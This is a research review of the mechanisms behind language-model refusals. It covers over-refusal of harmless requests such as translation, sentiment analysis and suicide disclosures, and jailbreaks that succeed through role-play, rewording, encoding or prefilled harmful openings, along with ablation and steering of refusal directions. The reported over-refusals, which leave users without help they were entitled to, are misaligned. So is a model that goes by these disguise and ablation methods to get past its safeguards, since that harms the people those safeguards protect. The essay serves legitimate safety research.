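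When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku "How do I detect a bomb?", the model gives ordinary safety advice, such as leaving suspicious objects alone and calling the police. When the user writes "bomb" as separate letters, the model refuses. Anthropic's research notes *Circuits Updates* (April 2025) quote the reply as "I do not provide advice about creating explosives or weapons," even though the user asked only about detecting a bomb.

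Adding the request to make a bomb gives a minimal pair in two spellings.

| Request | Ordinary spelling | Separate letters |
|---|---|---|
| How to detect a bomb | Answers | Refuses |
| How to make a bomb | Refuses | Refuses |

The verb determines the reply when the words are spelled normally but has no effect when their letters are separated. The spelled-out request to make a bomb also contained extra instructions, but the model refused the detection question both with and without them.

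The model also reaches refusals by different routes. Anthropic's earlier Transformer Circuits Thread work traced a direct request to make a bomb. In that case, the object and the action combine into features for making a bomb before the harmful-request features activate, so the action helps trigger the refusal.

In the spelled-out version of the same request, the model assembles the letters into the word, and the bomb features then feed directly into the harmful-request features. Anthropic found no features specific to making a bomb. The verb contributed only weakly, through an early feature at "make" that feeds one of the earliest harmful-request features. This suggested that the model would still refuse if "make" were changed to "detect", and when the researchers tried it, the model refused in almost the same words. They discovered this error from the graph, which makes the graph more convincing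 than one fitted to a known result.

This looks very much like what the category hypothesis describes, since the topic reaches the general harm signal and the action has little effect on it. But the topic can't be the whole cause, because the model recognises the same topic in the ordinary question and answers it. One bomb feature that promotes several harmful-request features doesn't readily explain the refusal either, because it is more active on the ordinary question than on the spelled-out request. Overlooking the verb is also not enough to cause a refusal. In Anthropic's earlier work on a different disguise, the model recognised that a request was about a bomb, missed that it was about making one, and answered.

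Something about the spelling must therefore push the model towards refusal, but the graph does not show what. Most of the paths leading back from the early harmful-request features end in error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the extracted features don't capture. The researchers speculate that the separate letters resemble disguised requests that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for obscured text that would support this. If they are right, the model does sort the request into a coarse category, "disguised request" rather than "bombs".

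### Why the refusal mentions creating explosives

A second graph, traced back from the word "creating", suggests that the model wrote "creating explosives" because it had already begun to refuse, rather than because it misread the question. It combined the idea of a bomb with a tendency to name something harmful that it would refuse, and creating explosives fits that description better than detecting them.

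The researchers tested this by pushing groups of features to −10 times their normal activity:

- With the features that promote the word "bomb" suppressed, the features that promote "making" fell to 1% of their original activity. The model now refused to help with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups", which Claude does refuse but which has nothing to do with bombs.
- With the refusal features suppressed, the features for "making" went silent and the sentence continued with "bomb detection", an accurate description of the question.

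The second result suggests that the information about detection was available all along, because the model described the question correctly once it no longer had to complete a refusal. A refusal that misdescribes a request is therefore poor evidence of how the model understood it.

The feature labels need similar care. Judging by the public examples, some features in the graph seemed to be specifically about making bombs, which would undermine the argument. But one of them evidently represents bombs in general. When the team tested it on more varied text, it reached 114% of its maximum in the public examples on a question about what "bomb" means in slang, compared with 89% on a phrase about how to make a bomb. It also responded to usernames and the bomb emoji.

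Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting. They cover a handful of requests to one model, and the interventions go far outside the features' normal range. The case shows that a model can lose track of a decisive verb, but not how often this happens.

### Recognising the task and refusing anyway

Maskey and colleagues used many more requests to study a conflict between topic and task. They put harmless, sensitive and directly harmful texts into instructions for five tasks: translation, sentiment analysis, rephrasing, decryption and answering questions from a supplied passage. In a typical wrong refusal, Llama-3.1-8B would not say whether the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" was positive, negative or neutral.

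The researchers counted any refusal of a benign task as an over-refusal, no matter how alarming the text was. They made an exception for rephrasing, because rewriting a harmful text can itself be harmful.

The task was readable from the first layer, and the model's activations clustered by task, most sharply at layer 12 of 32. Within a task, refused and answered requests were separated much more weakly, and that separation peaked at a later layer. In a larger set of requests, the average activations for refused and answered requests within a task were about half as far apart at layer 12 as the averages for two different tasks.

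The model therefore still represents a wrongly refused translation request as a translation request. It refused none of the benign comparison requests, so the quoted text causes the refusal, not the instruction to translate. Topic and task are both coarse categories, but here they conflict, and the alarming topic can override the harmless task.

The clusters are weaker evidence than they look, because requests for the same task share templates and would lie close together even if the model had settled on refusing some of them. The experiment also doesn't separate the topic from individual words in the quoted text, so the word "kill" alone might explain the result.

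The topic of a request doesn't always determine whether a model refuses. Maskey and colleagues extended the experiment to twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts, and found that the same text could lead to a refusal under one instruction and an answer under another. The table shows their over-refusal rates for the nine tasks they considered benign.

| Task | Benign requests | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
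| Translate | 49 | 36.7% |
| Analyse sentiment | 47 | 27.7% |
| List keywords | 645 | 24.0% |
| Draft a message | 186 | 6.5% |
| Label parts of speech | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle the characters | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle the words | 186 | 0.5% |
| Decrypt | 60 | 0% |
| Answer from a passage | 30 | 0% |

The model often refuses to analyze the sentiment of alarming text, which takes a one-word answer, but almost never refuses to shuffle the words, even though that means repeating the entire text. Having to repeat the text therefore doesn't seem to explain the refusals. The topic may affect refusals more when the model has to work with the text's meaning, as it must for translation, sentiment analysis and keyword tasks.

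Not every row fits this guess. Answering from a passage also requires understanding, yet it drew no refusals, though 30 requests are too few to conclude much. Decryption is a special case because the alarming words were hidden in a cipher. The figure for drafting messages depends on the researchers' judgement that 59 other refusals in that task were justified because a drafted message could restate harmful content.

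These differences show that the task affects whether the model refuses, so the model cannot be responding only to an alarming topic. Even for translation, it answered most of the requests. It seems to weigh the topic against the task but give some tasks too little weight.

### Whether wrong refusals share a mechanism with correct ones

If a model refuses a harmless request because it treats the request as harmful, removing the ordinary refusal direction should fix the error. Maskey and colleagues argue that this works poorly because wrong refusals have directions of their own. They calculated an over-refusal direction at each layer:

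*v* = average activation on harmless requests refused − average activation on harmless requests answered

At layer 17, the cosine similarity between *v* and the refusal direction was 0.41. If *v* is scaled to length 1, ablating the refusal direction removes a part of *v* with length 0.41 and leaves a part with length √(1 − 0.41²), or about 0.91. Most of the difference between refused and answered harmless requests therefore remains. The ablation could still prevent most of the refusals, because later layers might rely mainly on the part it removes.

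They compared this global ablation with an earlier method from the same group, task-specific steering, which changes activations only within a task's region. A developer has to specify in advance which tasks are harmless.

| | Before | Global ablation | Task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful requests refused | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Task-specific steering did better on both counts, eliminating the wrong refusals in the sample and preserving more of the correct ones. But it still cut refusals of harmful requests by more than half, so it was far from selective. Steering at layer 30 alone reduced wrong refusals to about 18%, which suggests that much of the decision can still be changed very late in the model.

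The researchers also looked for individual attention heads that caused the errors. They replaced a head's output on a request the model refused with its output on one the model answered. The three most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30, each reversed only 3 of 49 wrong refusals. As in Frank's experiments on larger groups of heads, no single component seems to determine whether the model refuses.

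The claim that wrong refusals differ from task to task is based on only two tasks, since the original set contained 48 wrong refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis. The steering results come from single runs. A probe separated wrong refusals from correct ones almost perfectly, starting at the first layer. But the harmful and merely sensitive texts came from different datasets, so the probe may have picked up differences in wording, as the researchers acknowledge.

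The claim is also weaker for models other than Llama. For each model, Maskey and colleagues computed a separate direction for each task and measured how much of that set a single direction could capture.

| Model | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

Only Llama shows a large gap between the directions for wrong and correct refusals. In Gemma, the two directions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. Even in Llama, the similarity was 0.67 on the larger set of tasks, well above the original 0.41. The clustering by task replicated in all three models. Maskey and colleagues therefore describe their account of wrong refusals as established for Llama and weaker elsewhere.

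### When someone asks for support

A different kind of harmless message gives a different result, even in the same Llama model. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how eight models respond to social media posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They are expressing distress and not asking for help to harm anyone, and a refusal may leave them without support. Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B refused or deflected 10% to 19%. Most of the other models rarely did.

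The researchers built a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out everything about suicide and self-harm. How far a post's activation pointed along this direction predicted whether Llama would refuse it, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93. Ablating the direction on sets of posts that contained extra refusals cut Llama's refusal rate from 30–39% to at most 0.7%, while ablating a random direction left most of the refusals in place.

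The general refusal direction therefore does drive these wrong refusals, which seems to contradict Maskey and colleagues. This may be partly because the interventions differed in strength. Goel and colleagues' ablation cut Llama's refusals of ordinary harmful requests from 87% to 2%, whereas Maskey and colleagues' ablation left 20%. A weaker ablation would leave more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, whether or not wrong refusals have their own mechanism. The inputs also differ, since a disclosure contains no instruction to translate or classify anything.

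Ablating the direction in Phi-4-mini removed almost all explicit refusals, but the model still deflected or otherwise failed to engage with 10% to 19% of the posts. The direction seems to control explicit refusal more than disengagement in general.

The researchers say their results do not establish that the models mistake a cry for help for a harmful request because both mention suicide, and one of their other experiments makes this explanation less likely. When they gave the models labels describing the themes of each post, such as loneliness or suicidal thinking, Llama's refusals of posts from Reddit fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. If recognising the topic were enough to trigger refusal, naming it should have produced more refusals. The labels may have helped because they also made the writer's distress explicit, which gave the model information about the purpose of the message.

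Instructions written with clinicians also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. In Phi-4-mini, they worked partly by shifting activations along the refusal direction, away from refusal. When the researchers reversed that shift on the Reddit posts, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%. The same reversal did not bring refusals back in Llama.

The ablation suppressed refusals but increased the share of Llama's replies to Reddit posts with at least one flagged problem, such as inattention to the person's distress or inaccurate information, from 48% to 72%. The share of replies that mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm fell from 74% to 53%. The ablated direction may carry some of the information the model uses to recognize danger, which is important for both refusals and supportive replies. The clinicians' instructions, by contrast, reduced both refusals and flagged problems.

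### Mixed signals before the reply

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal*, Zhang and colleagues give a competing account in which wrongly refused requests overlap with harmful ones. Their probes classified most wrongly refused requests as harmful, though the probes may have reacted to wording. Like Zhou and colleagues, they also converted activations from intermediate layers into words. In Llama-3-8B, ordinary requests again produced positive words and harmful requests produced negative words, but wrongly refused requests produced a mixture.

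A mixture suggests a conflict rather than a confident mistake about what the user wants. A probe with only two labels would hide this because it must assign each request one of the two.

The mixture may also help reconcile the overlap with the task clusters. The requests in this study came from OR-Bench and shared no task instructions. When a request consists mostly of a standard instruction, the task accounts for much of the variation between activations, and alarming text shifts them only slightly. Without such an instruction, the alarming content may be the most noticeable difference. The same push towards refusal could then look small in one study and large in the other.

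In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang and colleagues studied what pushes a model toward refusal by adding single words to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time. The ten words with the strongest measured effect on the model's activations, mostly sexual or violent terms, raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words of the same length.

Feed-forward processing in the late layers accounted for 73% of the shift towards refusal, and direct attention to the harm-related word for 1%. At the end of the prompt, the model paid no more attention to that word than to its neutral counterpart. The model therefore doesn't simply copy a refusal signal from the word.

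The phrase "early inference" conflates when the push towards refusal forms with when the information behind it becomes available. Here, the push forms late, but its size depends heavily on information available at the start. The researchers could predict how strongly a word would push the model towards refusal on average from the word's representation outside any context, with a rank correlation of 0.84, so a late decision can still rest on crude information.

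A word's effect on refusal does depend on the rest of the prompt, and the same word evidently has more effect in a request that already looks suspicious. The researchers ranked about 71,600 words by this effect. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile when added to harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, but only at the 70th when added to prompts it normally answered. The two rankings correlated only modestly, at 0.32.

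According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, training links refusal to innocent wording, and the same training may also link refusal to topics. If bombs appear in training mostly in requests the model should refuse, training does little to teach the model the difference between making a bomb and detecting one.

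## Why some disguised harmful requests are answered

The topic of bombs can lead a model to refuse a harmless question about detecting them. Under-refusal may be the same error in reverse, with an innocent-looking category leading a model to answer a request whose specifics are harmful. The toy model with category-heavy weights makes both mistakes because it gives the specifics too little weight. A real model can fail this way only if it has the harmful specifics available before its first word and gives them too little weight. But it may also answer because it never recognised the harm, or recognised it only after it had begun to answer.

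### Harm that the model never recognises

In 2023, Wei and colleagues coined the term "mismatched generalisation" for the gap between what a model can understand and what its safety training covers. They warned that the gap might be worse in larger models. This fits a later result from Chua and colleagues, who gave Llama 3.1 harmful requests in an unusual format. The 8-billion-parameter version answered 35% of them, and the 70-billion-parameter version answered 69%.

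Reblitz-Richardson found signs of this training history in OLMo-3-7B. The directions that carry moral content formed during the original training, and chat training only rotated them, to a cosine similarity of 0.757 with their earlier versions. The refusal direction had a similarity of just 0.155 to the direction the same method found before chat training. Refusal in this model is largely a later addition, so it plausibly covers fewer kinds of input, though the measurement doesn't show this.

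Mismatched generalisation describes a gap in training but does not specify which step fails inside the model. A disguise might prevent the model from judging the request harmful, or it might stop that judgement from leading to a refusal. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 without access to their internals, so they could not determine which of these happened.

Anthropic's interpretability team investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer one disguised harmful request. The user asked how to make a bomb but hid the word "bomb", so the model had to work it out. The model began its reply with the correct word, but the team's attribution graph contained no representation of a bomb before the model wrote it. Separate computations had each made part of the word more likely, and the model had never combined them into the concept of a bomb.

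Once the word "bomb" was in the reply, the model represented the topic but didn't connect it with the request to make one. The two most relevant harmful-request features reached only about 30% and 10% of their level for a direct request. When the researchers intervened at that word, strongly activating a feature for making a bomb could produce an immediate refusal, while activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to at most 6%.

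This is a case of missing information. When the reply began, the activations did not contain the combination of object and action that made the request harmful. In the toy model, *d* would be 0, so even sound weights would produce an answer. If the error had been a wrong category, the model would have had both the object and the action and still grouped the request with innocent ones. The model recovered the coarse topic first, and that did not trigger a refusal. An innocent category may still have helped, because some of the push towards answering came through features for recipes.

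A model that misses the content of a disguised request may still refuse it. Anthropic found that another way of hiding the same word made the model refuse more, even when the question was harmless. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows the same effect on a larger scale, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, each in plain text and in an altered written form. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

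| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Altered, harmful | Altered, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when the text was altered. All four models could decode the text in a separate check, so the refusals weren't due to an inability to read it. In two of the models, the standard instructions placed around the text caused the loss of this distinction, rather than the altered characters. These models seem to react to the look of a disguise, which is itself a coarse category, but one that leads to refusal. Mistral refused far more harmful requests in disguise than in plain text. The effect also depends on the disguise, since Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless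 ones when the text was altered in a different way.

### Harm that the model recognises without refusing

Chua and colleagues used the separate harmfulness and refusal directions from Zhao's work to study disguised requests. They measured how far each request's activations point along each direction and used the two values as its coordinates on a plane.

The table shows where three kinds of successful disguise fell at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. The last column lists similar signals that the researchers measured after the reply began.

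| Request | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | High | High | High |
| Harmless | Low | Low | Low |
| Disguised by role-play | High | Suppressed | High |
| Disguised by rewording | Below harmless requests | Active | High |
| Disguised by format | Near harmless requests | Near harmless requests | Moderate |

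Role-play is the only disguise where the model clearly recognizes a request as harmful and still answers it. Requests in a disguised format look like harmless ones on both measures, which is consistent with the model missing their harmful content. Reworded requests come closest to showing the model infer the wrong category, because it represents them as less harmful than ordinary harmless requests. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the requests' resemblance to benign kinds of text.

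The model answered the reworded requests even though they activated the refusal direction. Adding that direction normally produces refusals. The activation may have been too weak or may have appeared in too late a layer, but the plane doesn't show which.

A low harm signal is also ambiguous because the researchers computed the harmfulness direction from 300 openly harmful requests in AdvBench and 300 ordinary ones from another source. A disguised request might score low just because it doesn't read like AdvBench. The kinds of request were less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B, where role-play and reworded requests both had moderate to high values on both signals at the layer shown. Only the disguised format again overlapped with harmless requests.

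Better evidence on role-play comes from requests matched on topic. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They calculated the average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless versions, once for plain requests (*r*) and once for the same requests inside a role-play (*δ*). The score

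(*δ*·*r*) / (*r*·*r*)

gives the share of the original difference that survives. If *r* is (10, 0) and *δ* is (8, 3), the score is 0.8, and if *δ* shrinks to (1, 2), it is 0.1.

When role-play stopped a model from refusing, the score in the late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the marker tokens that open the reply. Because the paired requests share a topic, topic can't explain the difference that remains between them at the request. The models still represented what made the request harmful, but that information had lost most of its influence by the time the reply began.

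The score at the opening markers also fell when the models still refused, to between 0.26 and 0.30, so the loss is a matter of degree. For most of the models, the role-play condition also removed a standard system prompt, which could have contributed to the drop. Gemma 2 9B had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, scoring 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the opening markers.

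The researchers then changed the activations at those markers. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal in up to 100% of cases, though they built and tested this edit on the same requests. On separate requests, an edit that counteracted one part of the role-play raised refusals of harmful requests by 59 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 75 in Gemma. But edits of this kind also raised refusals of the matched harmless requests, by 34 and 87 points. They made the models more likely to refuse overall but did not restore their ability to refuse selectively.

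The gap between recognition and refusal also appears in agents, which act by sending commands to other programs. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a harm direction from ordinary conversation to requests that models carried out through such commands. The direction still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, even though the models refused less often. Nothing hides the content of these requests, so failure to recognise it is unlikely to explain the lower refusal rate.

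### Harm that the model recognises too late

In the case that Anthropic traced, the model recognized the request as harmful from the words of its own reply. When the reply restated the request, the features for making a bomb rose to roughly 80% of their level for a direct request, and then the harmful-request features rose too. Even then, the model had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal. It finished the sentence, providing some harmful information, and then declined to give details.

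The model recognized the harmful request late because it needed to have the object and the action together, which happened only after it had written them down. Nothing suggests that it first classified the request as harmless and then changed that classification.

Chua and colleagues report a similar recovery across many requests. Reworded harmful requests had registered as less harmful than harmless ones, but they produced a strong harm signal once Llama was writing the answer. The signal also rose for requests in a disguised format, but by less.

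This is weaker evidence of late recognition than it may seem. A signal in the middle of a harmful answer may reflect the harmful text the model has just written rather than a new understanding of what the user wanted. The researchers also measured each kind of request at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible. During the reply, the harm and refusal directions overlapped more in Qwen (cosine similarity 0.69) than in Llama (0.27), so the return of both signals in Qwen is partly a single finding.

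### Whether successful disguises share a signature

If a single mechanism explained most under-refusals, successful disguises should produce similar activations inside the model. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* by combining 300 harmful requests with 35 kinds of disguise. For each of five open models, they trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would give a harmful answer. The median success rate of the disguises was between 2% and 10% in four of the models, and 26% in a Mistral model.

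The probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two when they were trained and tested on the same kinds of disguise. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful kinds and left one out of training at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted kind was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that different disguises work through different features of the prompt. The exception was the Mistral model, whose probes did consistently better on unfamiliar disguises. Kirch and colleagues describe this model as lacking safety fine-tuning.

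The probes' high accuracy on familiar disguises may have a simpler cause. Some kinds of disguise succeed far more often than others, so a probe could predict success by identifying the kind. Such a probe would fail on a new kind even if all the successes shared a mechanism. However, the probes did detect something that affects behaviour, because changing activations along the probes' directions made the models more or less likely to comply with plain harmful requests. The poor transfer is consistent with the varied positions on Chua and colleagues' plane, but it can't by itself rule out a shared mechanism.

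### How much a coarse category can explain

No study has measured what share of under-refusals occurs because the model infers the wrong category or gives the category too much weight. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is relevant because it tests eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, both plainly worded and disguised, and classifies each disguise by how it gets past a model's safeguards.

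Even a clear difference between those classes would be hard to interpret. If role-play worked more often than encoding the text, that would not clearly favour the category account. Role-play can suggest an innocent category, while encoding mostly hides content, but the harmful specifics remain visible inside the model during role-play. The benchmark also uses the versions of each disguise that worked best in preliminary tests, so its success rates are a poor guide to how often each failure occurs in ordinary use.

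Models may also answer because a harmless task outweighs the harmful content they are given. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) gave nine models harmful text to translate, summarize or polish. On average, they produced harmful responses to 51% of translation requests, 40% of summary requests and 32% of polishing requests. These rates may differ partly because a translation reproduces everything in the original, while a summary can leave out the worst parts.

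One could dispute that these answers are errors, because Maskey and colleagues would have counted refusing to translate such text as over-refusal.

A result on grammatical form suggests that a harmful request seldom gets answered just because it looks innocent. In *Mood Matters*, amplifying one feature related to sentence form caused refusal every time, but suppressing it led to harmful answers in only 8% of cases. The researchers think a separate signal of harmful meaning keeps the refusal in place. Commands and statements had the most wrong refusals and also the highest refusal rates on harmful requests, at 100% and 98%. These forms seem to make the model more cautious about everything, whereas an overweighted category should also have let harmful requests through.

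Under-refusal therefore only partly mirrors over-refusal. The closest match is role-play, where the model represents the harm and answers anyway, much as it can represent a request as harmless and still refuse. A coarse "role-play" signal could be outweighing the specifics of the request, but no experiment has isolated such a signal. The simple version of the category hypothesis, in which the model misjudges the request itself, best fits the reworded requests. Neither version explains why models answer requests whose harmful content they never put together. On present evidence, a wrong category probably accounts for a minority of the kinds of disguise that researchers have traced, though this doesn't show how many answered requests each kind produces.

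## Whether the first words or written reasoning reopen the decision

When Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processed a disguised harmful request, it found that the model detected the harm only after its own reply had restated the request. The words a model writes can therefore give it information that it missed when it first read the request. If refusal errors come from a coarse initial classification, each further word gives the model a chance to correct it. How much the model uses that chance depends on its safety training and on whether it reasons in writing before it answers.

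### Safety training that mostly affects the opening

Models that answer without written reasoning seldom change course. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models they came from. They measured how far the two versions disagreed about each successive token of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

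*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) · ln(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the safety-trained model assigns to the next token *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the base model assigns to it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. For example, if the only possible tokens are "I" and "Sure", and the safety-trained model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the base model assigns them 0.1 and 0.9, *D* is about 1.76. If both models assign the same probabilities, *D* is 0.

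On harmful answers to 330 requests, the divergence between the safety-trained model and a model without safety training was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the two models continue it in much the same way. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

A few opening words can also make a base model look safe. With no opening supplied, the Llama and Gemma base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the researchers made the reply begin with a stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", the rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the model and the phrase. Base models have already learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows "I cannot", so safety training can achieve most of its effect just by making such openings likely. Conversely, when the reply already contained the start of a harmful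 answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write model replies for training have no reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. Training on rewards doesn't supply such examples either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a more general cause, the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier text, which Wei and colleagues had pointed out in 2023.

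Shallow training explains why a model continues with a wrong opening, but not why it produced one. The model processes the whole request through every layer before producing the first token, and these experiments don't show whether that token depends on the request's topic, wording or specifics.

### What the model recognises while it answers

A model can keep encoding evidence of harm without acting on it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) read models' activations partway through harmful and harmless replies, both at the latest token of the reply and at an inserted copy of the marker tokens that normally open the model's turn. At the inserted markers, simple probes distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families. Probes at the latest token were substantially less accurate.

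Inserting the markers also changed what the models wrote. When the researchers started Claude Sonnet 4's reply with 100 tokens of harmful text, the model switched to a refusal less than 25% of the time. With the markers inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. Training has made models likely to refuse after these markers but unlikely to refuse mid-answer, so a model may have the information it needs at a point where it seldom refuses. In a less well-aligned DeepSeek model, the markers restored fewer refusals, although a probe there still detected nearly all the harmful replies.

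The probe's accuracy does not show that the model has reconsidered the request, because by then the conversation contains a long stretch of harmful text, which is much easier to recognise than a disguised request. Before the reply began, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and separated only as the reply grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this early ambiguity helps disguised requests succeed. But as with Zhou and colleagues' plots, overlap in two dimensions can hide a small, consistent difference that a probe would find.

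Recognition also seems to come before refusal in Gemma-3-27B. In the translated activations that Hauke and colleagues examined, explicit refusal appeared mainly once the answer began, well after the first signs of concern.

Refusal may also need support at every token. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and major Indian languages. Multilingual models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a less widely used language. The researchers computed a harm direction in each language from 100 harmful requests and a matched harmless version of each. At layer 11 of 19, the English direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, so a failure to detect harm doesn't explain why refusals differ by language.

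They then added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass through the model. This made a refusal word about 5.5 times as likely at that layer and about 1.9 times as likely by layer 14, but the effect was gone at the output. When they added the direction again at every token the model wrote, it refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size caused refusals in about 13% of cases. The harmless requests were close counterparts of the harmful ones, so if the harm direction worked through the topic alone, it should have affected both.

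Kompella and Mahajan conclude that Sarvam-30B builds up a refusal over many tokens rather than in a single pass. But adding a direction at every token is also a much stronger intervention than adding it once. In the single-pass test, the refusal word was extremely unlikely with or without the intervention, perhaps because Sarvam-30B writes reasoning before it replies. The researchers tested their conclusion only on Sarvam-30B, and not on their second model, which writes no reasoning.

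### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning

A reasoning model can write hundreds of words before it starts its reply, which should give it time to correct a mistaken first judgment of the request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue that current models mostly don't use their reasoning this way. They tested four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised, and 6,750 harmless requests that look risky. Each model answered each request once, and the researchers counted a reply as a refusal if at least three of four automatic classifiers labeled it one.

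The researchers then trained a probe to predict the final outcome from the activation at the first token of the reasoning. They scored it with AUROC, the chance that a random refused request scores higher than a random answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three refused requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answered ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The refused request scores higher in five of the six possible refused-answered pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

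With harmful and harmless requests scored separately, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models. Within the harmless requests, the probe had to predict which ones the model would wrongly refuse, so it could not succeed merely by telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

AUROC measures ranking, so the researchers also reported balanced accuracy, which ranged from 76% to 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of refusals and the share of answers that the probe predicts correctly. A classifier that saw only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance, so the signal came from the activation rather than the choice of word.

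Some of the probe's success may come from how the researchers assembled the requests. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless requests from OR-Bench but only 3% of those from CoCoNot, so a probe could do slightly better by using signs of which test set a request came from. It could use a request's topic in the same way.

### How much the reasoning changes

An early prediction would matter less if the models often changed course later. To test this, Ri and colleagues wrote eight chains of thought per request with each model, cut each chain off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight replies from each cut-off point. If *q* is the share of those replies that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is the average of

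4*q*(1 − *q*)

This measure is 0 if all eight replies agree, 0.44 if one differs from the rest and 1 if they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning and then fell further. If every reply had been a coin toss, the average would have been 0.875.

Low disagreement means that replies from the same partial chain match each other, but they may still differ from the replies the model would have given after more reasoning. For example, if every reply from the first 20% of a chain is a refusal and every reply from the first 80% is an answer, disagreement is 0 at both points.

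In a finer test, three other language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards an answer or neutral. The researchers looked for swings between refusing and answering, and sampled 100 replies from just before and just after each swing. Only 15% to 34% of the chains of reasoning contained a swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the replies. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the replies already had the same outcome. A sentence such as "but this could be harmful" is therefore poor evidence that the model is still undecided.

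The remaining swings show that written reasoning can affect the replies. When a swing changed the replies significantly, it moved them in the direction of the new sentence 87% to 98% of the time.

Ri and colleagues also compared the models with reasoning turned on and off, sampling 32 replies per request in each setting. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. At the low end, 30% of requests changed, which is too many to ignore.

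Those changes did not make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to refuse fewer harmless requests but also answered more harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite. In terms of the toy model, reasoning seems to move the threshold for refusal rather than give more weight to the specifics of the request. If the models used reasoning to correct a coarse initial judgment, both kinds of error should have become rarer.

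Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, found even smaller differences on 200 harmful requests. Turning reasoning on or off changed the non-compliance rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, or three requests, in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The result extends the comparison to two commercial models, though responses that changed in opposite directions would cancel out in the overall rate.

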